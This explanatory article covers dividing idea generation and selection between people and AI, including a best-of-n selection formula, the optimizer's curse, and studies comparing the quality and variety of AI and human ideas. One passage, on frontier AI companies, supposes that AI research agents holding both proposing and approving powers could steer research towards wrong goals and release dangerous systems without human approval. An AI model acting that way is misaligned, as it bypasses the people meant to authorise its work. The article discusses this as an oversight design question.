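# Generating options and choosing among them: how to divide creative and strategic decisions between people and AI

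## What are generation and selection, and how can they be divided between people and AI?

Creative and strategic work involves generation and selection. Generation means producing options, such as designs, plans, slogans or markets to enter. Selection means comparing the options and committing to one or a few. Until recently people did both, often the same people in the same meeting. Artificial intelligence (AI) can now do either or both, so anyone who runs such work has to decide how to divide them between people and AI.

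*AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) compared ideas from people and AI for new products for college students, priced under $50. It defines an idea as a novel match between a need and a solution. Its example is a student's proposal for a high-heeled shoe whose heel folds down or comes off, which meets the need to dress up and still walk in comfort.

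The shoe is an option, meaning a candidate that the company could adopt. The pool is all the options that exist when selection begins, say 200 product ideas. At the screen, the team compares the options in the pool and discards most of them. Product developers schedule this step as a "gate". If one party makes the first cut and another makes the final choice, the options passed between them are a shortlist. For example, an assistant or a piece of software might pass ten ideas to the head of the company.

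A team loses almost nothing by discarding an idea, so a bad idea does no harm as long as somebody drops it. Terwiesch and colleagues compare ideas to financial options because the holder can always abandon an idea, so its value cannot fall below zero. The outcome depends on how good the best idea in the pool is and whether the team picks it.

### Why options have become cheap

The AI discussed here is mostly the large language model (LLM), a program that has learned from an enormous body of text to predict which word comes next. A user gives it a written instruction, called a prompt. The model writes its reply word by word, typically picking words that have a high probability of coming next, as Boussioux, Lane and colleagues explain in *The Crowdless Future?*. Developers also train the model on people's ratings of its replies, which makes it more likely to produce text that people like. The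 choice of words usually involves some chance, so one prompt can produce many different replies. The company can ask for a hundred student products in a single prompt, or send the same prompt repeatedly.

AI makes a large pool of ideas much cheaper to generate. The standard estimates that Terwiesch and colleagues cite put the cost of an idea in a company at tens to hundreds of dollars, including meeting time, travel and overheads. At $50 each, a pool of 200 costs $10,000. A language model can write a dozen full product concepts in seconds, as Huang, Yu and colleagues (2026) note in *Too Late to Prune*. Each additional concept costs close to nothing.

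Reading ideas has not sped up the way generating them has, unless AI does the reading too. If a careful look at one idea takes five minutes, 200 ideas take about 17 hours and 1,000 take more than 83. Choosing therefore takes a larger share of the work. Huang and colleagues built an experiment on the claim that screening is now the constraint.

Some organisations had more ideas than they could easily sort long before language models. De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues (2026), in *Innovating with Generative AI*, describe a set of 153 idea contests that drew over 74,000 submissions, nearly 500 for each contest. Such organisations need help with sorting. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026), a paper on AI in organisational decisions, calls this service "triage" and uses "option-set expansion" for help when alternatives are scarce. A company that buys option-set expansion may soon find that it needs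 triage too.

### Five arrangements

Google's advertising service happens to offer three of the possible divisions of labour for one small job, writing the text of an advert.

In the first arrangement, AI generates options and a person selects among them. When an advertiser gives Google a web address, for example, a language model writes headlines and descriptions based on the site. Google's *How to build a Performance Max asset group using generative AI* tells advertisers to select the ones they like, and they can prompt for more. Mondelez, the maker of Oreo biscuits, develops recipes in a similar way. Reuters' *From shampoo to cookies, consumer products get an AI makeover* (2026) reports that AI generates the recipes, some of them unconventional, and human experts then evaluate them. An earlier report, NDTV's *How Oreo Is Using AI To Create New Flavours And Release Them Faster*, adds that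 people still taste every recipe, and that the company's tool used an older kind of machine learning than the generative AI in ChatGPT. The arrangement therefore doesn't require language models, though they have made it available to anyone with a browser.

The roles can be reversed, so that a person generates and AI selects. For a Google responsive search ad, the advertiser writes three to 15 headlines and two to four descriptions. The software shows different combinations to people who are searching and learns which perform best, according to Google's *About responsive search ads*. If each ad shows three headlines and two descriptions, 15 headlines and four descriptions can be arranged in more than 32,000 ways, too many for a person to compare by hand. The advertiser keeps some control because it can pin a line, such as a legal disclaimer, to a fixed position.

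People and AI can both generate options while a person selects among them. Boussioux and colleagues ran a contest for business ideas in the circular economy, which means reusing materials instead of throwing them away. Human entrants from around the world and GPT-4, a leading model in 2023, supplied 234 solutions. Each of 300 human evaluators judged 13 solutions drawn at random. This was a research exercise, and much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, but teams create a similar mix when members bring their own ideas and a chatbot's to a meeting.

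In a fourth arrangement, AI makes the shortlist and a person makes the final choice. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* (2026) reports that the Spanish foundation La Caixa uses language models to find and reject grant proposals that are unlikely to succeed. To avoid losing good proposals that no one has read, La Caixa sends the lowest-scoring ones to human experts for a quick review. *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) describes La Caixa as apparently the first funder to adopt such a system. Antler, a global venture capital firm, similarly uses an AI assistant to screen large numbers of founders' applications each year, according to *Ghost Framing Theory* (2026).

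How much reading a shortlist saves depends on how it is compiled. For the 153 contests, Kireyev and colleagues combined a language model's ratings with past ratings by human experts to predict which entries the sponsors would pick as finalists. De Freitas and colleagues report that a platform using this method could find every finalist while reviewing 28.4% fewer submissions than if it had sorted them by the experts' average score. Most of the gain came from weighting the human ratings better, and less came from adding the language model's ratings.

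Finally, AI can do both the generating and the selecting. Google's advertising software can write headlines and descriptions from the advertiser's web page and show them only when it predicts they will do better than the advertiser's own. Google's *About text customization in Performance Max campaigns* states that the feature is on by default and that Google refreshes the text at least every 48 hours. An advertiser can switch it off or remove individual lines afterwards, but nobody has to approve a line before it runs. The two tasks can also be split between AI agents (programs that work with some independence). In *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* (2026), one agent proposed ideas and another evaluated them and sent back comments.

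There are other ways to divide decisions. *Organizational Decision-Making Structures in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Shrestha, Ben-Menahem and von Krogh, 2019) sorts them by how human and machine judgements combine. An organisation can delegate a decision fully to AI, have a person and an AI judge in sequence, in either order, or aggregate their judgements into a single verdict. The third structure is a way of sharing selection, in which a person and an AI score the same options and the organisation merges the scores.

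In practice, one arrangement can also turn into another without anyone deciding that it should. A manager who receives three short AI-written plans, each with a plausible justification, may come to approve the top one every time, even though the manager is still formally the one selecting. *Behavioural feasible set* calls this drift "delegated judgement", and it turns the first or the fourth arrangement into the fifth.

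### Proposing and approving before AI

The case for keeping the two tasks in different hands is much older than language models. The economists Fama and Jensen (1983), in *Separation of Ownership and Control*, wanted to explain why large organisations survive when the people who run them do not own them. They broke the decision process into four steps:

- initiation, the generation of proposals;
- ratification, the choice of which proposals to implement;
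- implementation, the carrying out of what has passed;
- monitoring, the measuring of performance and the handing out of rewards.

The same people typically handle initiation and implementation, which Fama and Jensen together call "decision management". They call ratification and monitoring together "decision control".

Their argument depends on who bears the consequences of a decision. Shareholders receive whatever remains after the firm has paid everyone else, so they bear the loss when a product fails. The manager who proposed it may lose very little, and may therefore favour projects that suit the manager better than the owners. Fama and Jensen argue that organisations of this kind limit the problem by ensuring that no individual has exclusive rights over both the management and the control of the same decision. A board ratifies the chief executive's major initiatives, and each level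 of a hierarchy ratifies the initiatives of the level below. Fama and Jensen find the same pattern in large law and accounting partnerships, mutual funds and nonprofits, which have little else in common.

Separating proposal from approval takes time and loses information, so it is sometimes not worthwhile. In a small firm, one or two people may hold nearly all the relevant knowledge, which is hard to pass on. It is then efficient for them to both propose and approve, provided they also own the firm and so bear the losses from their own mistakes. The standard case is a founder who designs the convertible shoe, decides to make it and has invested their own savings.

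In these terms, generation is initiation and selection is ratification. A language model loses nothing if the shoe fails, so by Fama and Jensen's reasoning, someone who answers for the result should do the ratifying. But this argument about incentives doesn't establish that the ratifier can tell a good shoe from a bad one. The same theory also holds that decisions should be made by whoever has the relevant knowledge. Where AI is the better judge, the two principles conflict, and much of the dispute over automated selection is about which should take priority.

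AI companies now face a version of this in their own research. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) distinguishes "direction-setting" (deciding what questions to investigate and what experiments to run) from "authorization" (the final go or no-go). The paper warns that AI agents with both powers could steer a research programme towards the wrong goals and also release dangerous systems without human approval. The classical remedy would be to give the two roles to separate agents. Fama and Jensen wrote about human organizations, so they did not address whether two copies of one model count as separate.

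### Three standards for a good choice

To judge whether a person or an AI chose well, researchers need a measure of how good the options were. They use three such measures, and the convertible shoe might score well on one and badly on another.

The most demanding standard is a measured outcome, such as sales or money raised. *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs* (2026) applies it to new ventures. People and language models ranked the ventures before the market had responded, and were scored on how often they put a pair in the right order. But outcomes are slow to arrive and exist only for options that somebody carried out. If the company screens out the shoe, it will never learn how well the shoe would have sold. De Freitas and colleagues point out that this makes the failures of screening invisible.

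Expert opinion is quicker, and it covers options that nobody will ever build. Huang and colleagues had four expert raters score every product proposal in their experiment. But experts often disagree. *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* cites research on 4,000 social science grant proposals in which the correlation between reviewers was 0.2, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no relation. Squaring that figure shows that one reviewer's scores account for about 4% of the variation in another's. An AI that matches such a panel has learned to imitate its judgments, which may be wrong. De Freitas and colleagues warn that a model trained on a panel's past decisions also learns the panel's biases, and they recommend training on results after launch wherever those exist.

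The third standard is the chooser's own preference. It suits cases where the chooser has to live with the result, like the founder who will spend two years on the product, or the advertiser who keeps the headlines they like. An outsider can hardly tell them they are mistaken about what they want. But people construct their preferences when asked, according to De Freitas and colleagues' summary of the psychological research, and their answers shift with the wording, their mood and the other options. In 2006 consumers could not have told a researcher that they wanted a touchscreen phone, because they had never used one.

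Some studies use a measure that falls between these standards. Terwiesch and colleagues judged product ideas by purchase intent, which is how likely potential customers said they were to buy. Purchase intent measures the preferences of buyers, not those of the team that has to choose, and it is used to predict sales, although people who say in a survey that they would buy a product are not committed to buying it.

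## How much is a larger pool worth, and how much is a better chooser worth?

Once a company has settled on a measure of value, it can do better by generating more options or by choosing among them more accurately. A short formula gives the worth of each improvement. It treats every new idea as a random draw from a source whose ideas vary in quality around an average.

In *Idea Generation and the Quality of the Best Idea*, Girotra, Terwiesch and Ulrich (2010) measured a group's performance by the best ideas it identified, whereas earlier research had used the average quality or the number of ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues explain that, by this standard, a company benefits from more ideas and a higher average quality. It also benefits from more variation in quality, because it can discard the bad ideas. The formula combines these three factors with the chooser's accuracy.

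### The formula, step by step

Suppose the company judges ideas for student products by their first-year profit. Across all the ideas it might generate, profit follows a normal distribution (the bell curve) with mean m = $100,000 and standard deviation s = $30,000. The standard deviation, called the "spread" from here on, measures how far values typically lie from the mean. If the company picks an idea at random, it can expect a profit of $100,000.

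A perfect chooser would take the best of the n ideas in the pool. On average, that idea is M(n) spreads above the mean, where M(n) is the expected maximum of n draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and spread 1. M(n) has no simple formula, but *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* lists its values for pools of up to 200. M(5) is about 1.16, M(20) about 1.87 and M(100) about 2.51. The best of 20 ideas is therefore worth about $156,000 on average.

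A real chooser sees only each idea's score. The chooser's accuracy, *a*, is the correlation between the scores and the true values. If scores and values are jointly normal, an idea that scores one spread above average has an expected value only *a* spreads above average, and error accounts for the rest of its score. At an accuracy of 0.3, for example, an idea that scores two spreads above average has an expected value 0.6 spreads above average.

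The chooser takes the top score, which on average lies M(n) spreads above the average score. The expected value of the chosen idea is therefore:

m + a × s × M(n)

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) derives the same result for AI judges that pick the best of several chatbot replies. The result implies that a is also the share of the possible gain that the chooser captures, so a chooser with an accuracy of 0.3 gets 30% of what a perfect chooser would gain over a random pick.

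Landesberg compared five language models as judges on about 500 prompts with four replies each, using existing quality scores as the true values. The most accurate judge had a correlation of 0.70 with those values and captured 69% of the possible gain, while the least accurate had a correlation of 0.23 and captured 19%. The formula held up reasonably well across the five models, though newer ones have since replaced them all. Huang and colleagues provide a looser check for creative work. They calculated that a pool of 20 ideas instead of four should raise expert ratings by 0.46 points, close to the 0.49 they observed, although they assumed a perfect screen.

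### Five times the ideas or twice the accuracy

The table shows the gain over a random pick, in spreads.

| Accuracy | 5 options | 20 options | 100 options | 1,000 options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.97 |
| 0.6 | 0.70 | 1.12 | 1.50 | 1.94 |
| 1 | 1.16 | 1.87 | 2.51 | 3.24 |

With 20 ideas and an accuracy of 0.3, the company gains 0.56 spreads, or about $17,000. Increasing the pool to 100 ideas raises the gain to 0.75 spreads, about $23,000. Doubling the accuracy to 0.6 with only 20 ideas raises the gain to 1.12 spreads, about $34,000. The company would need more than 6,000 ideas to gain that much from a larger pool alone, and reading them at five minutes each would take over 500 hours.

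Pool size has a weak effect because a new idea matters only if it is better than every idea already in the pool. The 101st idea has a one in 101 chance of being the best so far.

Still, enlarging the pool is sometimes better than improving accuracy. Going from 20 ideas to 100 adds 34%, about as much as raising accuracy from 0.30 to 0.40, and with AI the extra ideas may be far easier to get than the extra accuracy. If the chooser's accuracy is already 0.8, the larger pool helps more than even perfect accuracy, which would add only 25%.

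Because the formula multiplies the two terms, each makes the other more valuable. Doubling accuracy from 0.3 to 0.6 adds 0.56 spreads when there are 20 ideas and 0.75 when there are 100. A good chooser is therefore worth more when options are easy to produce. If the chooser's accuracy is zero, a thousand ideas are worth no more than one. If accuracy is negative, a larger pool makes the choice worse. This can happen when buyers want something new and the chooser marks down whatever looks unfamiliar.

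### Spending the same reading time on fewer ideas

One way to judge ideas more accurately is to have several people read each one and average their scores. *Decision System Engineering* (Arbuzov, 2026) explains that averaging removes errors that are independent from one judge to the next, but not errors the judges share.

Suppose the company can afford 100 readings, and a single reader has an accuracy of 0.3. The next table shows the formula's results for four ways of using them. In the middle column, the readers' errors are independent. In the last column, any two readers' errors on the same idea have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because they have similar tastes.

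| How the company uses 100 readings | Gain, independent errors | Gain, errors correlated at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 ideas, 1 reader each | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 20 ideas, 5 readers each | 1.07 | 0.70 |
| 10 ideas, 10 readers each | 1.09 | 0.60 |
| 5 ideas, 20 readers each | 0.95 | 0.46 |

The company does much better by discarding 80 of the 100 ideas unread and reading each of the other 20 five times if its readers are independent, but slightly worse if they are like-minded. So before a company pays for a larger panel, it needs to know how often the panel's members make the same mistakes. Arbuzov calculates that 12 evaluators whose biases have a correlation of 0.9 remove bias about as well as 1.1 independent ones would. Adding evaluators also makes the averaged score steadier, so the panel looks more reliable while staying almost as biased.

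### When the options resemble one another

So far this section has treated each idea as an independent draw, but ideas from a language model tend to be more alike than ideas from people. A company that asks one for 100 product ideas for students might get 100 variations on a desk lamp, all of which would fail if students didn't want desk lamps.

To allow for this, split each idea's value into a part that the whole pool shares and a part of its own. Let r be the correlation between the values of any two ideas in the pool, which is also the shared part's fraction of the variance. The chooser can't gain anything from the shared part, because it is the same whichever idea they pick. The variance that remains is (1 − r) × s², and its square root is the spread within the pool. The gain becomes:

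a × s × √(1 − r) × M(n)

At r = 0.5 the square root is 0.71, so the company loses 29% of its gain. With an accuracy of 0.3, the gain from 100 ideas falls from 0.75 spreads to 0.53, about what 16 unrelated ideas would give. At r = 0.9, 100 ideas are worth fewer than three unrelated ones.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it holds the judge's accuracy constant. When ideas differ less in value but the judge's errors stay the same size, the errors hide more of the differences and accuracy falls. A judge with an accuracy of 0.3 across all ideas would have an accuracy of only 0.22 within a pool where r = 0.5. The gain from 20 ideas would then fall from 0.56 spreads to 0.29, rather than to 0.40.

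Landesberg found such a drop when GPT-5 scored four replies to each of 5,000 prompts. Across all the replies, its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores, but 81% of the variation in the reference scores lay between prompts. Among replies to the same prompt, which is where the choice takes place, the correlation was 0.27. The judge captured only 21% of the possible gain, partly because it used about 20 distinct scores and gave both replies the same score in two thirds of the pairs. Adding deliberately bad replies to the test raised the overall correlation to 0.82, although the judge was no better at separating the close ones. A company that wants to know how good its chooser is should therefore test it on ideas as similar to each other as those in the real pool.

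The company can also draw on several sources. If five sources each supply 20 ideas and each has its own shared part, the company can choose between sources as well as within them. In every case, the similarity that matters is in value, which is harder to observe than similarity in wording. For example, two lamps with nearly identical descriptions may sell very differently.

### Why the winner disappoints

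The formula gives the winning idea's true value, which is usually a good deal lower than its score. Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that people who pick the option with the highest estimate should expect to be disappointed, even if the estimates are unbiased (right on average for each option).

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that the top-scoring idea's score is, on average, either right or too high. The top-scoring idea may not be the best one. Its score is at least as high as the best idea's score, and its true value is no higher than the best idea's true value. So its score exceeds its true value by at least as much as the best idea's score exceeds that idea's true value. The best idea's score is right on average, because true value alone determines which idea is best.

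The effect is largest when the options are equally good, because error alone decides the winner. With three such options, the winning estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations of the error on average, and with ten, by 1.54. Real differences between the options reduce the effect, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. If three options are spaced one standard deviation apart, the chooser picks the best one 73% of the time, and the winning estimate is still too high by 0.54 standard deviations on average. Their original paper gave 0.22 because of a mistake in the simulation, which they corrected in 2007.

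Suppose the judge's score for each student product is an unbiased forecast of its profit. Forecasts vary more than profits because they also contain error, and their spread is s / a. The winning forecast is therefore M(n) × s / a above the mean, while the winner's true value is only a × s × M(n) above it. The forecast overstates the winner's value by s × M(n) × (1/a − a), which is Arbuzov's result rewritten in terms of accuracy. This overstatement grows with the size of the pool and with the judge's noise.

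| Pool and accuracy | Winning forecast | Actual profit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 ideas, accuracy 0.6 | $193,000 | $134,000 |
| 20 ideas, accuracy 0.3 | $287,000 | $117,000 |
| 100 ideas, accuracy 0.3 | $351,000 | $123,000 |

At an accuracy of 0.3, going from 20 ideas to 100 adds $64,000 to the winning forecast but less than $6,000 to the profit. A manager who looked only at forecasts would greatly overestimate the benefit of the larger pool.

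Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate towards the value expected before the analysis. The company would multiply each forecast's distance from $100,000 by a², which is 0.09 at an accuracy of 0.3. The $287,000 forecast then becomes $117,000, which is correct on average. If all the forecasts are equally noisy, the correction leaves their order unchanged, so it can't help the company pick a better idea. But it can still prevent a bad launch. If the company could earn $150,000 by using the money elsewhere, it would launch the product based on the raw forecast but not the corrected one.

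The correction can change which option ranks first when some forecasts are noisier than others. An unusual product is harder to forecast, so its score is more likely to be far too high or far too low, and it will rank first more often than it should. Arbuzov gives an extreme example from auctions. Ten bidders compete for an item worth the same to all of them, and one knows its exact value. That bidder wins only if the other nine all underestimate the item, which happens about once in 500 auctions.

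Ben-Haim points out that it is hard to know beforehand what to expect. Companies that run many experiments can estimate it from their records. Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues (2026), at Meta, report that the experiments a company selects for launch often have inflated effects, and propose a correction that uses past data and adjusts for each experiment. A firm that launches two products a year has no such record and must guess.

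### What the formula leaves out

The formula leaves out the cost of generating and reading ideas. In the example, at an accuracy of 0.3, going from 20 ideas to 100 adds about $72 of profit per extra idea, and going from 100 to 200 adds about $21 each. The second hundred therefore loses money if people generate the ideas at $50 each, but is profitable if AI generates them for almost nothing and reading each one costs less than about $21.

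Evaluators may also judge less accurately when they have more ideas to read. De Freitas and colleagues argue that a high volume of ideas leads evaluators to use mental shortcuts that count against novelty. If accuracy falls from 0.30 to below 0.22 as the pool grows from 20 to 100 ideas, the company would have done better with the 20.

A systematic error does no harm to the ranking if it affects every idea equally, as when a judge scores them all ten points too high. A judge who favours polished writing is less accurate, and the formula can account for this only if somebody has measured the judge's accuracy on similar ideas. Accuracy measured on rough notes from staff may not hold for a pool of fluent AI proposals. The bias also matters more in a larger pool, because the top scorer will tend to be more polished whether or not it is a better product.

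The value of options may also not follow a bell curve. In some markets a few hits earn most of the money, so extra options are worth more than the formula implies. If value follows an exponential distribution, which has a longer upper tail, going from 20 options to 100 raises a perfect chooser's gain by 61%, compared with 34% under a bell curve. A single correlation is a poor measure of a judge's accuracy in such a market, because the judge can rank the ordinary ideas well and still miss the one hit.

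Errors can also have long tails, which makes the optimizer's curse worse. With 100 equally good options and normally distributed errors, the winner's score is too high by an average of 2.5 standard deviations of the error. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) cites a classical upper limit of 7 standard deviations for other distributions, provided the errors are independent and identically distributed.

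The formula also treats an idea's value as fixed once it is chosen, but teams then develop the idea. The gain from choosing well stays the same if development adds equal value to any idea, but shrinks if the team can repair a weak one. In that case, time spent comparing ideas also leaves less time to repair them. Huang and colleagues include this trade-off in their model of when AI should enter the work.

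## Are AI's options better than people's, and are they varied enough?

The value of a pool of ideas depends partly on their source, because sources differ in how good their ideas are on average and how much they vary. Researchers have compared people with AI on both, mostly using models that are now two or three years old. AI's ideas were often as good as people's or better on average, but they were nearly always more alike.

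### Product ideas rated by likely buyers

For their main test, Terwiesch and colleagues randomly drew 200 ideas for student products from a pool that 50 MBA students had produced in 2021, before chatbots were common. They gave the March 2023 version of GPT-4 the same instructions as the students and collected 100 ideas, then collected another 100 after showing it six ideas that had scored well in earlier years of the course. About 20 college-age Americans rated each idea for purchase intent, and the researchers converted the ratings into a probability of purchase.

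Purchase intent averaged 40.4% for the students' ideas and 46.4% for GPT-4's, or 49.3% when GPT-4 was given the examples. Suppose a company's staff have ideas that earn $100,000 on average, and that profit is proportional to purchase intent. A random GPT-4 idea, generated without the examples, would then earn about $115,000. A chooser with an accuracy of 0.3 would need to pick from about 13 staff ideas to do as well.

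The gap was wider among the best ideas. Of the 40 ideas in the top tenth, 35 came from GPT-4 and five from the students, so a GPT-4 idea was seven times as likely to rank that high.

Wording explains little of the gap between GPT-4's ideas and the students', at least for MBA students, who have had training in pitching. To test whether GPT-4 just writes better sales pitches, Terwiesch and colleagues had it rewrite all 200 student ideas in its own style and showed both versions to a new panel, with no rater seeing the same idea twice. Purchase intent was 0.9 percentage points higher for the rewritten versions, which could be chance, and the true effect is unlikely to exceed 2.3 points. Rewriting might do more for people who write badly.

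The ratings of the two versions had a correlation of only 0.53, so whether an idea ranked in the top tenth depended partly on chance. But random error in ratings tends to make the difference between two sources look smaller, so it is unlikely to have produced the sevenfold difference.

GPT-4 did worse on novelty. Another panel rated the ideas from 0% ("not at all novel") to 100% ("extremely novel"), giving the students' ideas 40.6% and GPT-4's about 36%. Novelty had almost no relation to purchase intent. When the researchers split the ideas at the median of both measures, the students and GPT-4 had the same number of ideas that were both novel and appealing. GPT-4 had more that were appealing but familiar, and the students had more that were novel but unappealing.

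### Other tasks and other partners

GPT-4's lead over MBA students doesn't carry over to every task. *Generative AI and Creativity* (Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel, 2025) pooled 28 studies with 8,214 participants. It reports differences as Hedges' g, the gap between two group averages divided by the spread of scores, with a correction for small samples. The difference between AI alone and people alone was indistinguishable from zero (g = −0.05). People with AI help scored higher than those without it (g = 0.27).

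The near-zero average of −0.05 combines results that vary widely with the task, the model and the people, so it doesn't show that people and AI are equally creative. AI led by 0.86 on the alternate uses task, in which participants list unusual uses for an object such as a brick, and trailed by 0.72 on creative writing. It beat laypeople by 0.92 and lost slightly to academics. GPT-4 had an advantage of about 0.50, whereas most other models had none. The average also depends heavily on which studies were included, since 52 of the 100 comparisons come from a single paper. Holzner and colleagues found signs that studies favourable to AI were missing, and when they adjusted for this, the average moved to 0.36 in AI's favour.

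An older contest for circular-economy business ideas had results much like those for student products. In 2023, Boussioux and colleagues found that evaluators rated people's ideas as more novel and GPT-4's as more valuable, both financially and environmentally. People also produced more of the extremely novel ideas.

A company might choose between pairing two people and giving one person a chatbot. Lai, Beaty and colleagues compared these options in *Creative or Uncreative Partner*, with 68 pairs of people and 72 people who each worked with GPT-4o. The partners took turns on the alternate uses task and on writing a short story. The pairs with AI seemed more original at first, but their lead disappeared once the researchers controlled for wordiness. Beaty told McAuliffe (2026), in *Q&A*, that the AI's ideas ran to about 13 words and people's to about three. Participants' own ideas were also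 less varied when they worked with AI than when they worked with another person, and this gap grew as they went on.

Wordiness is less likely to explain the result for the product ideas, because the students' ideas averaged 63 words and GPT-4's about 70. Lai and Beaty's result is about people working with an AI partner, and Lai suggests that participants may have been less engaged, so it doesn't show that the AI's own ideas were poor.

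AI did better when it had no human partner. *AI-AI co-creation outperforms human pairs in creative tasks* compared pairs of GPT-4 agents with 102 pairs of people on three problems: bad cafeteria food, disruptive staff parties and wasted water. In one version, one agent proposed a solution and revised it until the other scored it ten out of ten, which took about four rounds. Trained judges rated the agents' solutions as more creative than the human pairs' on all three problems. A single answer from GPT-4, with no revision, beat the human pairs on the first two problems but not on wasted water. The judges scored each solution separately, so the ratings don't show whether the agents kept arriving at the same ones.

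### How alike the ideas are

Researchers measure how alike two ideas are by converting each description into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and calculating how closely the two lists align. The result, called cosine similarity, is 1 for identical meanings and near 0 for unrelated ones. An adjustable book holder and an adjustable laptop riser score as similar, while a strap for carrying a water bottle scores low against both.

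The average similarity between two ideas was 0.22 for students and 0.41 for GPT-4, or 0.43 for GPT-4 with the examples. Terwiesch and colleagues then had a language model reword all 400 ideas to remove differences in style, and at least 80% of the gap remained. They found a gap in the same direction when they reanalysed three earlier studies, including the circular-economy contest.

Similar ideas hurt a company that wants one good product only if they are also similar in value. In this test, the quality ratings varied about as much among GPT-4's ideas as among the students', so picking well mattered about as much in either pool. Similarity is a bigger problem for a company that launches ten products, because they may all fail together. It also matters to a company that wants to discover needs it has never considered.

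A large pool of AI ideas can contain few distinct ones. Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 4,000 research ideas on each of several topics, and about 200 per topic were left after they removed near-duplicates. Experts still rated the AI's ideas as more novel than those of human researchers, but this gap closed when other researchers carried the ideas out.

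People who use the same model can also end up with more similar ideas, which researchers call homogenisation. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser asked 293 people to write eight-sentence stories and let some of them request up to five opening ideas from GPT-4. Readers rated these writers' stories 8% higher for novelty and 9% higher for usefulness than stories written without AI, and the least creative writers gained most. But the stories were also more similar to one another. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, in which each writer benefits from using AI while readers get a narrower range of stories.

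Holzner and colleagues estimate that AI assistance has a large negative effect on the diversity of people's ideas (g = −0.86). The estimate rests on only six comparisons from four studies, one of them Doshi and Hauser's, but removing any one comparison left it clearly negative.

When Terwiesch and colleagues had GPT-4o write 100 product ideas in 100 separate sessions, the ideas were much more alike than when it wrote them in long lists. Within a list, the model's earlier ideas are in its context, so it can avoid repeating them. Competing companies that each ask for one idea are using separate sessions, so they could end up with similar ideas.

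### Getting more variety out of a model

Terwiesch and colleagues tried several remedies. The table shows their variety score (one minus the average similarity) for 100 ideas from each source.

| Source of the ideas | Variety |
|---|---|
| MBA students | 0.773 |
| Models from four companies, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o, with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4o, solving needs that students had identified | 0.739 |
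| GPT-4o, with random design constraints | 0.735 |
| GPT-4o, told to draft ideas and then diversify them | 0.698 |
| GPT-4o, ordinary prompt | 0.679 |
| AI ideas that the model had made "bolder" twice | 0.575 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Having people supply the need and AI the solution works well, and Terwiesch and colleagues recommend this division of labour. For example, a student notices that people want to dress up and still walk in comfort, and the model looks for a solution other than a convertible shoe. But the approach may not need a person, because random personas, such as a nursing student who works nights, produced at least as much variety in the same paper's results. The benefit seems to come from giving the model many different starting points, which software can supply. A need that a real student reports may still be more valuable, since at least one person has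 it, but these tests measured only variety.

Asking for bold ideas backfired because many of the bolder ideas ended up with the same feature, often a scent. A more specific instruction may work better. Boussioux and colleagues found that telling GPT-4 to make each solution different from its previous ones raised novelty without reducing value.

Changing the model also helps, though newer models don't always produce more varied ideas. With an ordinary prompt, three models from 2024 and early 2025 scored about 0.75 for variety, close to the students. But o3-mini, which OpenAI released in January 2025, scored 0.495, partly because it kept proposing desk organisers. The most recent model in this comparison dates from February 2025.

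The simplest remedy is to generate far more ideas and select from them. Terwiesch and colleagues measured how far each student idea was from the nearest GPT-4o idea as the AI pool grew from 100 to 1,000 ideas. The average distance fell by an eighth, from 0.546 to 0.478, and was still falling when the pool reached 1,000. For the student idea that was hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711. The larger pool therefore came somewhat closer to the students' ideas, but somebody would have to read 900 more ideas to select from it.

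### Research ideas from newer models

Most tests of 2026 models are about scientific research, where published papers provide a large record of human ideas. In *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026) started from 11,683 papers in machine learning and the natural sciences. For each paper, they identified four to eight earlier works that had probably inspired it. They gave the titles and abstracts of those works to nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and asked each for a new idea.

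Many of the models' ideas started from the claim that separate lines of work needed connecting. Between 47% and 64% did so, depending on the model, compared with 12% of the human ideas. In a closer look at two of the models, 34% of their ideas proposed to "integrate" things, compared with 2% of the human ones. The human researchers more often proposed replacing one part of an existing method. The instructions may have encouraged the models to connect work, since they directed them to look for gaps across the papers, but Chen and colleagues saw the same preference with other prompts.

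Individual ideas could still be good. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly above the human papers on an automated measure of how precisely an idea identified a problem, so a reader who saw only one of its ideas would have no reason to suspect the pattern. The pattern grew stronger in both models that Chen and colleagues tested when the models reasoned at length before answering. In one of them, the share of connecting ideas rose from 50% to 71%. Two models from different companies, given the same earlier papers, also produced ideas closer to each other's than to the human idea, so pooling models may help less here than it did with student products.

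Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *IdeaTaste*, tested whether AI would propose the work that researchers went on to do. They gave six models the literature of four fields of computing up to the end of 2025, collected more than 90,000 proposals and compared them with papers from 2026. Four of the models came out in 2026, but most of the six are among their makers' smaller and cheaper models. The proposals matched the ideas in the new papers only 18% as often as the new papers matched one another. The models matched the researchers' problems much more often than their approaches. Making the pool of proposals up to 17 times larger did not close the gap.

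A proposal that matches no paper could be an opportunity that researchers have missed. To check, Zhong and colleagues had 11 experienced reviewers score 192 proposals and papers without being told which were which. On a 100-point scale, the proposals trailed the papers by four points on presentation and by 20 on expected success. The gap in expected success was 26 points for proposals that matched no paper and 15 for the others. The test was only partly blind, because the reviewers guessed that 86% of the proposals came from AI, compared with 39% of the papers. Results also varied by model. Proposals from DeepSeek-V4-Flash scored higher than the papers on soundness and contribution but still trailed them on expected success.

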